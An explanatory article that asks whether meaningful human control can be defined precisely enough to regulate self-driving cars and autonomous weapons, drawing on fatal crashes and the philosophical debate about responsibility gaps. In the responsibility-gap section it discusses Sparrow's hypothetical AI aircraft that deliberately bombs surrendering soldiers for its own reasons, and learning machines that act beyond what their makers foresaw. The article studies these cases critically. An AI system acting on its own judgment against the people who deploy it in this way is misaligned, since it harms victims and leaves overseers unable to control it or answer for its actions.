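# Can meaningful human control be specified precisely enough to regulate autonomous systems?

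## What meaningful human control means and what an enforceable rule needs

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep enough control over an autonomous system to steer what it does and be responsible for it. These systems include self-driving cars and weapons that pick their own targets. The phrase comes from the campaign against such weapons, and philosophers, engineers and diplomats have since defined it in several ways. A law needs wording that an official can check against a particular machine and the people around it.

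### A crash with a driver at the wheel

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, China, with its driver-assistance system controlling the steering and speed. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi's timeline, as reported by Carscoops, the system warned of an obstacle at 10:44:24 p.m. and began to brake. One second later, the driver took over, turned the wheel about 22 degrees to the left and applied 31% brake pressure. A few seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h and caught fire. All three people inside died, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*.

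According to the company's own log, the human in the loop was driving at the moment of impact, but that leaves open whether she had control of the car.

It can be argued that the driver of the Xiaomi SU7 had meaningful control. The system was driver assistance, and no authority had licensed the car to drive itself. Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, pointed out that such systems still require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the traffic. This one had already issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. The case against is that she had little time to react. At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres every second, and KrASIA put the barrier between 60 and 130 metres away when the system registered it. Her mother also recalled her saying that the technology was proven, while the owner's manual listed construction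 materials among the things that the collision warning might miss.

In a similar, earlier crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while a safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US transport-accident agency, found that the operator looked up from the area of her phone about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The agency said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed.

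A human's presence is not enough to establish meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally, or may have too little information or too few options to do anything useful. Even someone whose actions make a causal difference may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do. The SU7 driver made a causal difference, since the log records her steering angle, but the fact that "a human was in the loop" does not establish whether she met these other conditions.

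The campaigners who popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" had faced a similar difficulty with weapons. In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had said this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from Article 36, a British group that works on harm from weapons, compared the two texts and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. This required adequate information for the operator and planners, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person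 pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

People soon began using the phrase without the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that it could then be read as control over whole weapon systems, over their critical functions or over single attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the phrase to self-driving cars in 2018, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with measurements of their behaviour to assess control in partly automated cars.

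### Autonomy and the human's share of the work

Autonomy here means a system's ability to carry out a function without human input while it does so, and does not imply free will or a mind. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, treat it as a spectrum: the less a machine depends on people to observe, orient itself, decide and act, the more autonomous it is. One machine can be at several points on that spectrum for different functions. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers on its own, but a person chooses the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. A regulator most needs to know which functions run without a human, and the label "autonomous weapon" leaves that out.

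The human's share of the work also varies. A person may approve each action, as the crew of a British Reaper drone does when it commands every weapon release. A person may supervise, watching the system and stepping in when something goes wrong, which was the SU7 driver's job. Or a person may only set the task, like a passenger who gives a driverless taxi an address, or a commander who sends a weapon to search an area and attack whatever matches its target profile. Engineers usually call these three positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", though in everyday use "in the loop" also covers supervisors.

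An approver can have very little control, so the three do not form a reliable ranking from most control to least. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's statement at the international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes is exercising "little, if any, judgment".

Commentators disagree about whether somebody who only sets the task can have enough control. Article 36 held that setting a mission's parameters is clearly not sufficient, and the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro has insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda has argued instead that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance in time and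 space, but they doubt that existing procedures secure it, because commanders may not understand the systems well enough to judge where they will work.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore define control without reference to the human's position. Their account adapts a philosophical theory of moral responsibility and sets two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses the system and who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

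Tracking means that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant reasons changed, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as covariation. A closed lane is a reason to slow down, so a car that holds 116 km/h until it is a few seconds from the barrier has a tracking problem, whatever its record on open road. Tracing concerns people, and part of its purpose is to prevent a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one fits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how such a gap could open in an army. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and here no one does both. The same split could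 occur between a carmaker's engineers and its customers.

The two philosophers want tracking to hold "demonstrably and verifiably", which suggests that inspectors could check it. But they concede that whose reasons count, which reasons count and how responsive a system must be all depend on the context. Someone has to decide these questions, and the law has two ways to set when that happens.

### Precise rules and open standards

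A precise rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance: drive no faster than 120 km/h. An open standard leaves that to later judgement: drive at a reasonable speed. (A technical standard, such as an industry document on brakes, is a different thing and may consist largely of precise rules.)

Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, whereas an adjudicator sets a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more to use, because people must work out how a standard will apply before they act and the adjudicator must work it out again later. Where people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to comply with it.

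Suppose a precise rule costs an extra amount R to write and saves an amount s each time somebody applies it. It recovers the extra cost after R/s applications. On cost alone, precise rules therefore look more promising for cars than for weapons. Motorway driving involves enormous numbers of near-identical situations, so even an expensive rule about lane-keeping should recover its cost, whereas an attack on a particular building in a particular war may never recur in the same form.

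A well-known weakness of rules is that they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. A rule that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel prohibits an alert driver from resting her hands in her lap but allows a driver to daydream while holding the wheel. Adding detail can help, but Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from whether the law's content is set before or after people act. Both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

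An open standard can be enforced, but this depends on somebody examining the facts later and giving a reasoned decision, as courts regularly do after car crashes. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Article 36 observed that there is no way to explain where the tipping point lies, and counted this in the law's favour because it obliges human beings to make a moral judgement. That is a fair defence of the standard as a guide to conduct, but a weaker defence of its enforceability. Article 36 also complained that Britain kept its legal reviews of new weapons out of public view and its rules of engagement confidential. If no outsider sees the facts, the standard may never acquire the content that later decisions were supposed to give it.

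### Design, performance and management

A regulator who wants more precision must also decide what to specify. Technical requirements come in three forms, and each could address inattentive drivers. A design requirement prescribes equipment, such as a camera aimed at the driver's eyes in every car with automated steering. A performance requirement prescribes a measured result and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. For example, the car must detect within three seconds that the driver has looked away, in 95 out of 100 trials. A management requirement prescribes a process, such as requiring the maker to look for ways drivers could misuse the system, act on what it finds and keep records for inspection.

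Design requirements are the easiest to check, often just by looking at the equipment. But equipment can work without achieving the requirement's purpose. The SU7's hands-off alert went off, yet the driver still had only seconds to react to the barrier. Performance requirements come closer to the purpose, if a suitable measurement exists. It is harder to measure whether a commander understands a weapon than to time a machine's response to a command. Management requirements can cover hazards that no regulator foresaw, and they target failings like the one the NTSB found in Uber's risk assessment. But an inspector may end up checking little more than the paperwork.

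Real policies mix the forms. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, starts from the open standard that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under that standard, it requires verification, realistic testing and training, which are mostly management requirements. It also includes something close to a performance requirement, that a weapon should break off an engagement or seek its operators' input if it cannot complete the engagement as they intended. The form of a requirement does not determine how precise it is. For example, "run an adequate safety process" is a management requirement, but it is about as open as "keep meaningful control".

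### Five questions for an enforceable rule

Any requirement needs certain parts before anyone can enforce it. The five enforceability questions in the table below identify those parts. The questions are this reference's own test, and no treaty or court has established them. The table applies them to two toy rules, one as open-ended as possible and one that includes a number.

| Question | "Keep meaningful control" | "Stop within 10 seconds of the command" |
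|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Unclear: the driver, the commander, the maker or the state | Unclear: the maker who builds the stop function, or the operator who uses it |
| What is required? | Control, but over an unnamed object | Stopping, which is plain for a car and obscure for a missile in flight |
| At what threshold? | "Meaningful" | 10 seconds, with no figure for how often the system may fail |
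| Shown by what evidence? | No indication | No indication, though a stopwatch or a log would serve |
| With what consequence? | None | None |

The stopping rule's number supplies most of one answer and makes another easy to guess, but the remaining gaps are the same in both columns. Those gaps are easier to fill for the stopping rule. A competent drafter could finish it in an afternoon: before a model goes on sale, its maker must show in 1,000 logged trials, at speeds up to 120 km/h, that the car comes to rest within 10 seconds of the driver's command at least 999 times, and a model that fails may not be sold. To finish "keep meaningful control", the drafter would first have to decide what the control is over, whose reasons the system must follow and how much its users must understand. People disagree about those things for reasons unrelated to drafting.

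The finished stopping rule has a different defect. A car could have complied with it and still hit the barrier on the expressway in Anhui. A car that brakes evenly from 116 km/h to a standstill in 10 seconds travels about 160 metres. The barrier was 60 to 130 metres ahead at the instant of the warning, so even if the driver had given the command then, such a car would have reached the barrier at roughly 50 to 90 km/h. Ordinary cars can brake much harder than that, so a regulator could set a shorter limit. But no limit on stopping time, however short, affects whether the driver knows that she needs to give the command.

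## The responsibility-gap argument and its critics

A regulator cannot decide how much control to require without knowing what the control is for. According to one influential argument, its purpose is to keep people answerable, because machines that act on their own cause harms for which it would be unfair to blame anybody. Critics have disputed almost every step of that argument, and what a rule should require depends on which steps are sound.

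### A lost rover and a surrendering column

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that responsibility normally follows control. If a candle burns down a house while its owner is using it properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Control passes from the manufacturer to the owner when the owner can learn what the product will do, either from an operating manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. Matthias imagined a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

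Matthias next imagined a vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by that experience until it drives into a hole. The operator did not order this. The programmer can point out that the algorithm was sound and that the decision drew on data the vehicle collected after landing. Matthias gave a similar example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will approach a minimum, yet be unable to predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. The designer also has to permit some errors, because a system can't learn by trial and error without making them.

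Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with the later Article 36 paper, applies the problem to war. In its main example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot.

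Together the two papers support this argument:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise.
2. The people who make and use a sufficiently autonomous machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. So when it does something they could not predict or control, it is unfair to blame them.
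4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So there are harms for which it is fair to blame nobody.
6. A just war requires that somebody can bear responsibility for the people killed in it.
7. So it is wrong to fight a war with such machines.

Matthias concluded only that there is a responsibility gap. He thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practices and laws. Sparrow added the steps about the machine and about war, and concluded that autonomous weapons should not be deployed. He defended the sixth step by arguing that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. He accepted that accidents happen in every war, but objected to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to find a responsible person. He thought anti-personnel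 mines had the same fault.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow accepted that negligent programmers deserve blame, but careful ones have two defences. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices may come to reflect that experience more than the original program. Blaming the programmers would then resemble blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

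Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow conceded that this may be good enough if "autonomous" only means that the weapon is hard to predict. But he thought it strange to treat weapons this way when they are promoted for choosing targets well. If the machine really chooses, the commander's orders influence its actions but don't determine them, so it is unfair to punish her for its choice.

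This is the weakest part of his case because it depends heavily on what "really chooses" means, and he admitted that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post from the emerging-technologies think tank IEET, quotes the scholar Neha Jain's definition of a strongly autonomous robot as one that can act for reasons internal to it and in the light of its own experience. Many learning systems arguably meet some of that description, but the definition does not explain why a commander who knows that a weapon is autonomous in this sense should escape blame for launching it.

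Sparrow argued that a machine can be blamed only if it can be punished, and punished only if it can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would not comfort a victim's family if the robot could not suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that called for sympathy, it would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed would be as serious as sending a soldier to die. He compared machines that are autonomous but not moral persons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but lack the understanding to bear the blame.

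Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expected armies to abandon the requirement as combat became too fast for human reactions and enemies learned to jam the radio links. Approval may also give humans less control than it seems to. He described fighter pilots who rely on software to turn radar data into icons marking friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has made the final decision without controlling the identification it was based on.

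### More than one thing can go missing

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separated compensation from punishment. If a robot injures somebody and nobody was careless, the victim may have no one to sue, but lawmakers can solve that by making one party pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. People's wish to punish a culpable wrongdoer is harder to satisfy when there is none. Danaher cited evidence that every known society punishes, that people will punish those who break group norms even at a loss to themselves, and that they fit the punishment to how blameworthy the person was, even when they claim to favour deterrence.

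Danaher's retribution gap is therefore a mismatch between the punishment people want and what justice permits. He granted that someone who believes strictly in deserved punishment need not worry about it, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. His concern was that the gap could lead to scapegoating and a loss of trust in the law. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. The attacks are some evidence of anger but weak evidence for a retribution gap, since the safety operator and the company were both obvious targets for blame.

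*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem further. The gap that Matthias and Sparrow described is a *culpability gap*, in which everyone involved in a wrongful harm has a legitimate excuse. For example, a car may have a driver, an automated driving system from the carmaker, software from a second company, a learning component from a third and data from thousands of other drivers, and none of the people involved may have been able to foresee a crash.

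In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system cannot tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. In a *public accountability gap*, officials cannot give citizens the explanations they owe them. This happens when the real discretion moves from case workers to programmers and private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cited Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, where contractors could not or would not explain why their software had failed. The *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent harm. A soldier may know the law but have too little training on a new weapon to use it lawfully, or may give in to pressure from superiors.

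Only the culpability gap requires that nobody is to blame. A contractor who hides the reasons for a wrongful benefit cut is to blame, but there is still a public accountability gap. Critics who refute the numbered argument therefore do not rule out the other gaps. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. These gaps are easier to regulate, because an inspector can look at training records or ask an official for an explanation and see whether the official gives one.

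### The choice to deploy

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argued that commanders have control when they can choose between deploying an autonomous weapon, which carries the risk, and leaving it in storage, which does not. His argument may not cover an officer under orders to use the weapon.

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 uses in testing. A commander who plans to use it 2,000 times should expect about two such attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. She can therefore foresee that harm is likely, even though she cannot know which uses will cause it.

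Matthias had already rejected statistics of this kind because a success rate does not guarantee against a particular error. That standard is too strict, since a drunk driver cannot predict the particular crash either, and nobody accepts this as an excuse. A stronger objection follows from his account of machines that keep learning in use. Their behaviour keeps changing, so an error rate measured before deployment may no longer hold in the field. This objection would no longer apply if a regulator required manufacturers to freeze the software between testing and use, a requirement an inspector could check.

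Sparrow would reply that blame for deploying a weapon is different from blame for the killing. He is right, but his own comparison with child soldiers suggests that blame for deployment can be substantial. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of enlisting and conscripting children under fifteen and using them in hostilities. The court did not need to hold him responsible for each shot they fired.

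Other critics deny that the machines create a distinctive gap. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017), in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, held that everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to cover the new cases. People answer for risks that they should not have taken, and if nobody took such a risk, the harm was an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, developed a similar position by distinguishing operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A self-driving car has no operator, but its engineers are indirectly to blame for a crash if they were negligent. The same reasoning addresses the fear that companies will use their machines to escape blame, since anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong on their behalf is to blame for setting it up.

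Danaher gave the best reason to doubt that indirect blame is always enough. Large teams build sophisticated robots, and no single member controls the result. Each member may have been only slightly careless, so even a grave harm can leave each of them with only a little blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it arises in any large organisation. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI version reduces to this problem unless one treats collectives as agents that can bear responsibility.

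Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates "responsibility abundance" instead of a gap, leaving too many responsible people and the problem of how to deal with them all. The two may look much alike to a grieving family, since either way each person can point to somebody else. But the remedies differ, because when many people share responsibility, a law can select one of them in advance without treating that person unfairly.

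Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily exercised some earlier control that led to the uncontrolled situation and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. This criterion suits a company that sells a self-driving car, but it suits an army less well because a commander may deploy a weapon out of duty and expect no personal gain.

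Self-driving cars raise a converse difficulty for Himmelreich's argument. Da Silva (2024), in the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, observes that some AI cases involve nobody with a role like a commander's, such as when self-driving cars make errors that the developers could not reasonably predict. A passenger who types in an address has chosen to set off, but has no training in what the car can do and no duty to assess it. The nearest equivalent to the commander's choice is probably the manufacturer's decision to sell the car or the authority's decision to approve it.

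### Accepting responsibility without fault

Critics can also deny that responsibility needs as much control as Matthias supposed. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) treated responsibility as a set of flexible practices that people can extend to new technologies. Besides punishing, people ask for reasons and demand changes, and some of these responses make sense even towards a machine. For example, an engineer can correct a faulty system, and a user can stop trusting it. But correcting a weapon's software would not give the relatives of its victims what Sparrow thought they had a right to, so Tigard's proposal is better suited to preventing further harm than to answering for harm already done.

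In an earlier paper, *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that gaps exist and asked whether a person could close one simply by declaring that they take responsibility. Consent works this way when a patient changes what a surgeon may do by saying yes. Kiener thought people could make themselves answerable for what an AI system does, either before or after the harm occurs. He rejected the stronger proposal that commanders could make themselves liable to blame and punishment in advance.

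A regulator could apply this idea directly by requiring a named person to agree to answer for the system before anyone switches it on. Companies and armies might then nominate someone junior who signs without understanding the system. The tracing condition guards against this by also requiring that person to know what the system can do.

### Whether a gap would matter

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accepted that robots may kill people without anybody being to blame, but denied that this makes the robots impermissible. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and nobody concludes that building bridges is wrong. Simpson and Müller instead judge a technology by whether it distributes risk fairly. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise the view, society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the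 risk to each person affected, by setting a tolerance level for failure as low as engineers can achieve. Deaths within that level wrong nobody, even though there may be no one to blame for them.

The test's requirement applies to each person, so it differs from simply comparing total deaths. A weapon that saved many soldiers by exposing one village to much greater danger could reduce total deaths and still fail the test.

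Santoni de Sio and Mecacci replied that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas courts and lawmakers are still working out what it means for a system whose behaviour emerges from learning and from several companies' work. They also objected that a standard based on technological feasibility lets experts judge their own work. They noted that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion of what was reasonable. Feasibility is also a doubtful limit because if the best that engineers can achieve is still dangerous, the right response may be not to build the weapon.

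These objections concern who sets the level and how, but they do not refute the basic point. An ordinary artillery shell can also kill civilians when no one is at fault, and Sparrow does not call for a ban on artillery. His argument requires that autonomous weapons typically cause wrongful killings for which no one is to blame, and whether they do is partly an empirical question about how often they fail and why.

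Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?*, asked why gaps would matter if they did occur, and concluded that they need not cause much concern. Danaher himself later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some gaps have value. He pointed to decisions in which every option sacrifices something important, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Being responsible for such a choice is hard on the person who makes it, and giving some of these choices to a machine may relieve people of a burden that benefits no one.

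That may hold for a hospital that has openly debated its criteria beforehand. In war, the burden is useful because an officer who expects to answer for civilian deaths has a reason to hesitate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the point more generally: people who can systematically avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. This incentive does not depend on retribution, so even someone who thinks nobody ever deserves to suffer can regret losing it.

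### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, proposed dropping the idea of a responsibility gap. They argued that either the harm is blameless or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. On their view, the real problem is that some machines impose more risk than is morally acceptable. Their 2024 paper defined this problem as a control gap, which an agent has when its causal control over what happens is weaker than the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A car lacks this ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it had it, for example to slow down near children.

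Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also tried to show that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to assign the blame, which contradicts the definition.

The argument is valid for that definition, but Matthias did not define the gap that way. He described cases in which nobody has enough control to take on the responsibility, and he did not add that blame is fitting anyway. Danaher's gap, between a desire for blame and the absence of a suitable target, is coherent. The contradiction therefore refutes one formulation but does not resolve the underlying worry. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since recommended replacing the concept with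 two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

The positive proposal is more useful than the impossibility argument. It places a duty on enablers to make sure that no control gap exists, and they can breach it before any accident happens. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks listed four ways to comply:

- turn the artificial agent into a genuine moral agent, which they consider more realistic for organisations than for machines;
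- give its operators meaningful human control;
- add safety barriers, so that it needs less control;
- restrict where and how it operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Human control is thus one of several ways to meet the duty. If barriers and restrictions reduce the risk enough, the duty does not also require a human supervisor.

The difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Other critics have objected that, under this account, a machine would be acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replied that the standard may be stricter for machines, since people forgive human frailty more readily than design flaws. They gave no figure, and "morally acceptable risk" is about as open to interpretation as "meaningful control". But it is easier to make precise, because regulators in aviation and medicine already translate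 acceptable risk into failure rates, and testers can count failures.

### Legal responsibility in war

The law can hold someone responsible when nobody is morally to blame, and it can also leave a gap when many people are. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians commits a war crime, just as she would if she used a rifle. The case is harder if she expected a lawful attack and the weapon did something else. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and she had neither.

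Article 28 of the statute, on command responsibility, can hold commanders liable for crimes they did not order, but only if somebody else committed a crime. It applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes because she failed to control them properly. She must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or were about to, and she must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A malfunctioning weapon commits no crime, because it has no criminal intent, and the court can try only human beings. Article 28 could reach a commander who ignored reports that her operators were aiming autonomous weapons at civilians, but on its ordinary meaning it does not treat the weapon as one of her soldiers.

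Lawmakers could write a new rule to close the gap, and Danaher considered extending command responsibility to the senior managers of companies that release robots. He cited as a warning the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general executed for crimes by his troops in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of what his troops had done. A rule as strict as the one applied to him punishes people who may not deserve it. If the law instead requires managers to have known more, the gap may return.

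State responsibility avoids the problem of intent because no prosecutor has to find a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. There must still be a violation, and several duties in international humanitarian law require only what is feasible or reasonable, so a state may argue that it broke no rule if a malfunction was unforeseeable. Victims also have few courts in which they can sue a foreign state for its conduct in war.

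In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of international humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, which would leave no war crime to prosecute. She proposed making states liable for serious violations as "war torts", much as civil law makes companies pay for harm from dangerous activities. This would provide compensation and give states a financial reason to buy safer weapons. It would not satisfy a desire to see somebody punished, and it would work only if states agreed to create a body that could hear the claims.

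### Reasons for control that remain

The positions lead to quite different rules, and only some of the rules require human control over the machine while it operates.

| Position | What a regulator should require |
|---|---|
| Sparrow: nobody can fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does | A ban on such weapons, with human approval of attacks as a temporary measure |
| Himmelreich: a commander with a choice has control | Test results that the commander sees before deployment, and freedom to refuse the weapon |
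| Kiener: people can make themselves answerable | A named person who accepts answerability before use |
| Simpson and Müller: fair distribution of risk matters more than blame | A maximum failure rate and a limit on the risk to any one group |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks: the problem is excessive risk | Acceptable risk, by human control or by other means |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci: several kinds of responsibility can fail | Training, explanations and disclosure, as well as rules on liability |

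If the critics are right that there is no culpability gap, the most obvious remaining reason for human control is safety, which supports it only where humans make the system safer. A supervisor who can stop a weapon that is making a mistake probably makes it safer. But Danaher noted that Google had argued for building its self-driving car without a steering wheel, because accidents were most likely when people interfered. Where that is true, a regulator who cares only about safety should be willing to remove human control.

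According to the dignity argument, a machine's decision to kill fails to respect the victim as a person, however accurate the machine is. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, conceded that the strongest form of this argument requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the weapon is only a commander's means of killing, the argument depends on conventions about what counts as respect, though he thought this enough to justify a prohibition. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), denied that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. The dignity argument is also in tension with Himmelreich's, because the stronger the case that the commander controls the killing, the harder it is to say that the machine decided to kill.

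Lawful judgement is a more promising basis for a rule on weapons. Article 36 pointed out that the ban on excessive civilian harm requires people to make a moral judgement. This duty applies before anyone is hurt, so it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards. It also specifies that the people who plan and order the attack must assess it. States can still disagree about how close to the moment of firing that assessment must be, and how much of it a commander may base on a machine's output.

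Neither of these last two reasons applies easily to cars, which are not meant to kill anyone. The case for human control of cars rests on safety and on the gaps in accountability and active responsibility, and a manufacturer may be able to close those gaps without asking the person in the driver's seat to do anything.

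## Whether the system responds to the right human reasons (tracking)

The tracking condition requires a car's behaviour to respond to people's reasons, which can happen without anyone steering. Under this condition, a car can therefore be under human control even if its manufacturer asks nothing of the person in the driver's seat.

The tracking condition can be hard to apply even in ordinary traffic. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated an automated car that comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane country road with a 30 km/h speed limit. The other lane is empty, but the car may not legally cross the solid line between the lanes. If it stays behind the cyclist, a kilometre takes twelve minutes instead of two.

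### Guidance control

The tracking condition comes from a theory of human responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how people can be morally responsible for their actions if everything they do has causes, including their genes and upbringing. They answered that responsibility depends on the process that leads to an action, which they called its mechanism. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

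A mechanism is moderately responsive if it would recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on them in at least some. A driver meets this condition if she would pass a cyclist on a clear road but wait if a lorry were coming. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast such people with an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and agrees that she ought to go, but cannot make herself leave the house. The condition requires only moderate responsiveness because people often do wrong while fully in control. A thief who would have walked away if a police officer had been watching can respond to reasons, so he is responsible for ignoring the other reasons not to steal.

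The ownership condition excludes people who act under brainwashing or similar manipulation. To own a mechanism, a person must have taken responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

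### From a mind to a traffic system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to machines. They start from the view, influential in the philosophy of mind, that people make decisions with their tools and surroundings as well as their brains. If that is right, the mechanism behind a person's action can include the machine they act through and other people. In the cyclist case, the mechanism includes the car, its passenger, its programmers, the solid line and the officials who decided to paint it.

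A mechanism like this has no single mind that could recognise a reason, so the two philosophers took another test of responsiveness from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person who correctly believes that it is raining knows it only if she would not believe it if it were dry, and would still believe it if it were raining in slightly different circumstances. If she meets both conditions, her belief tracks the weather.

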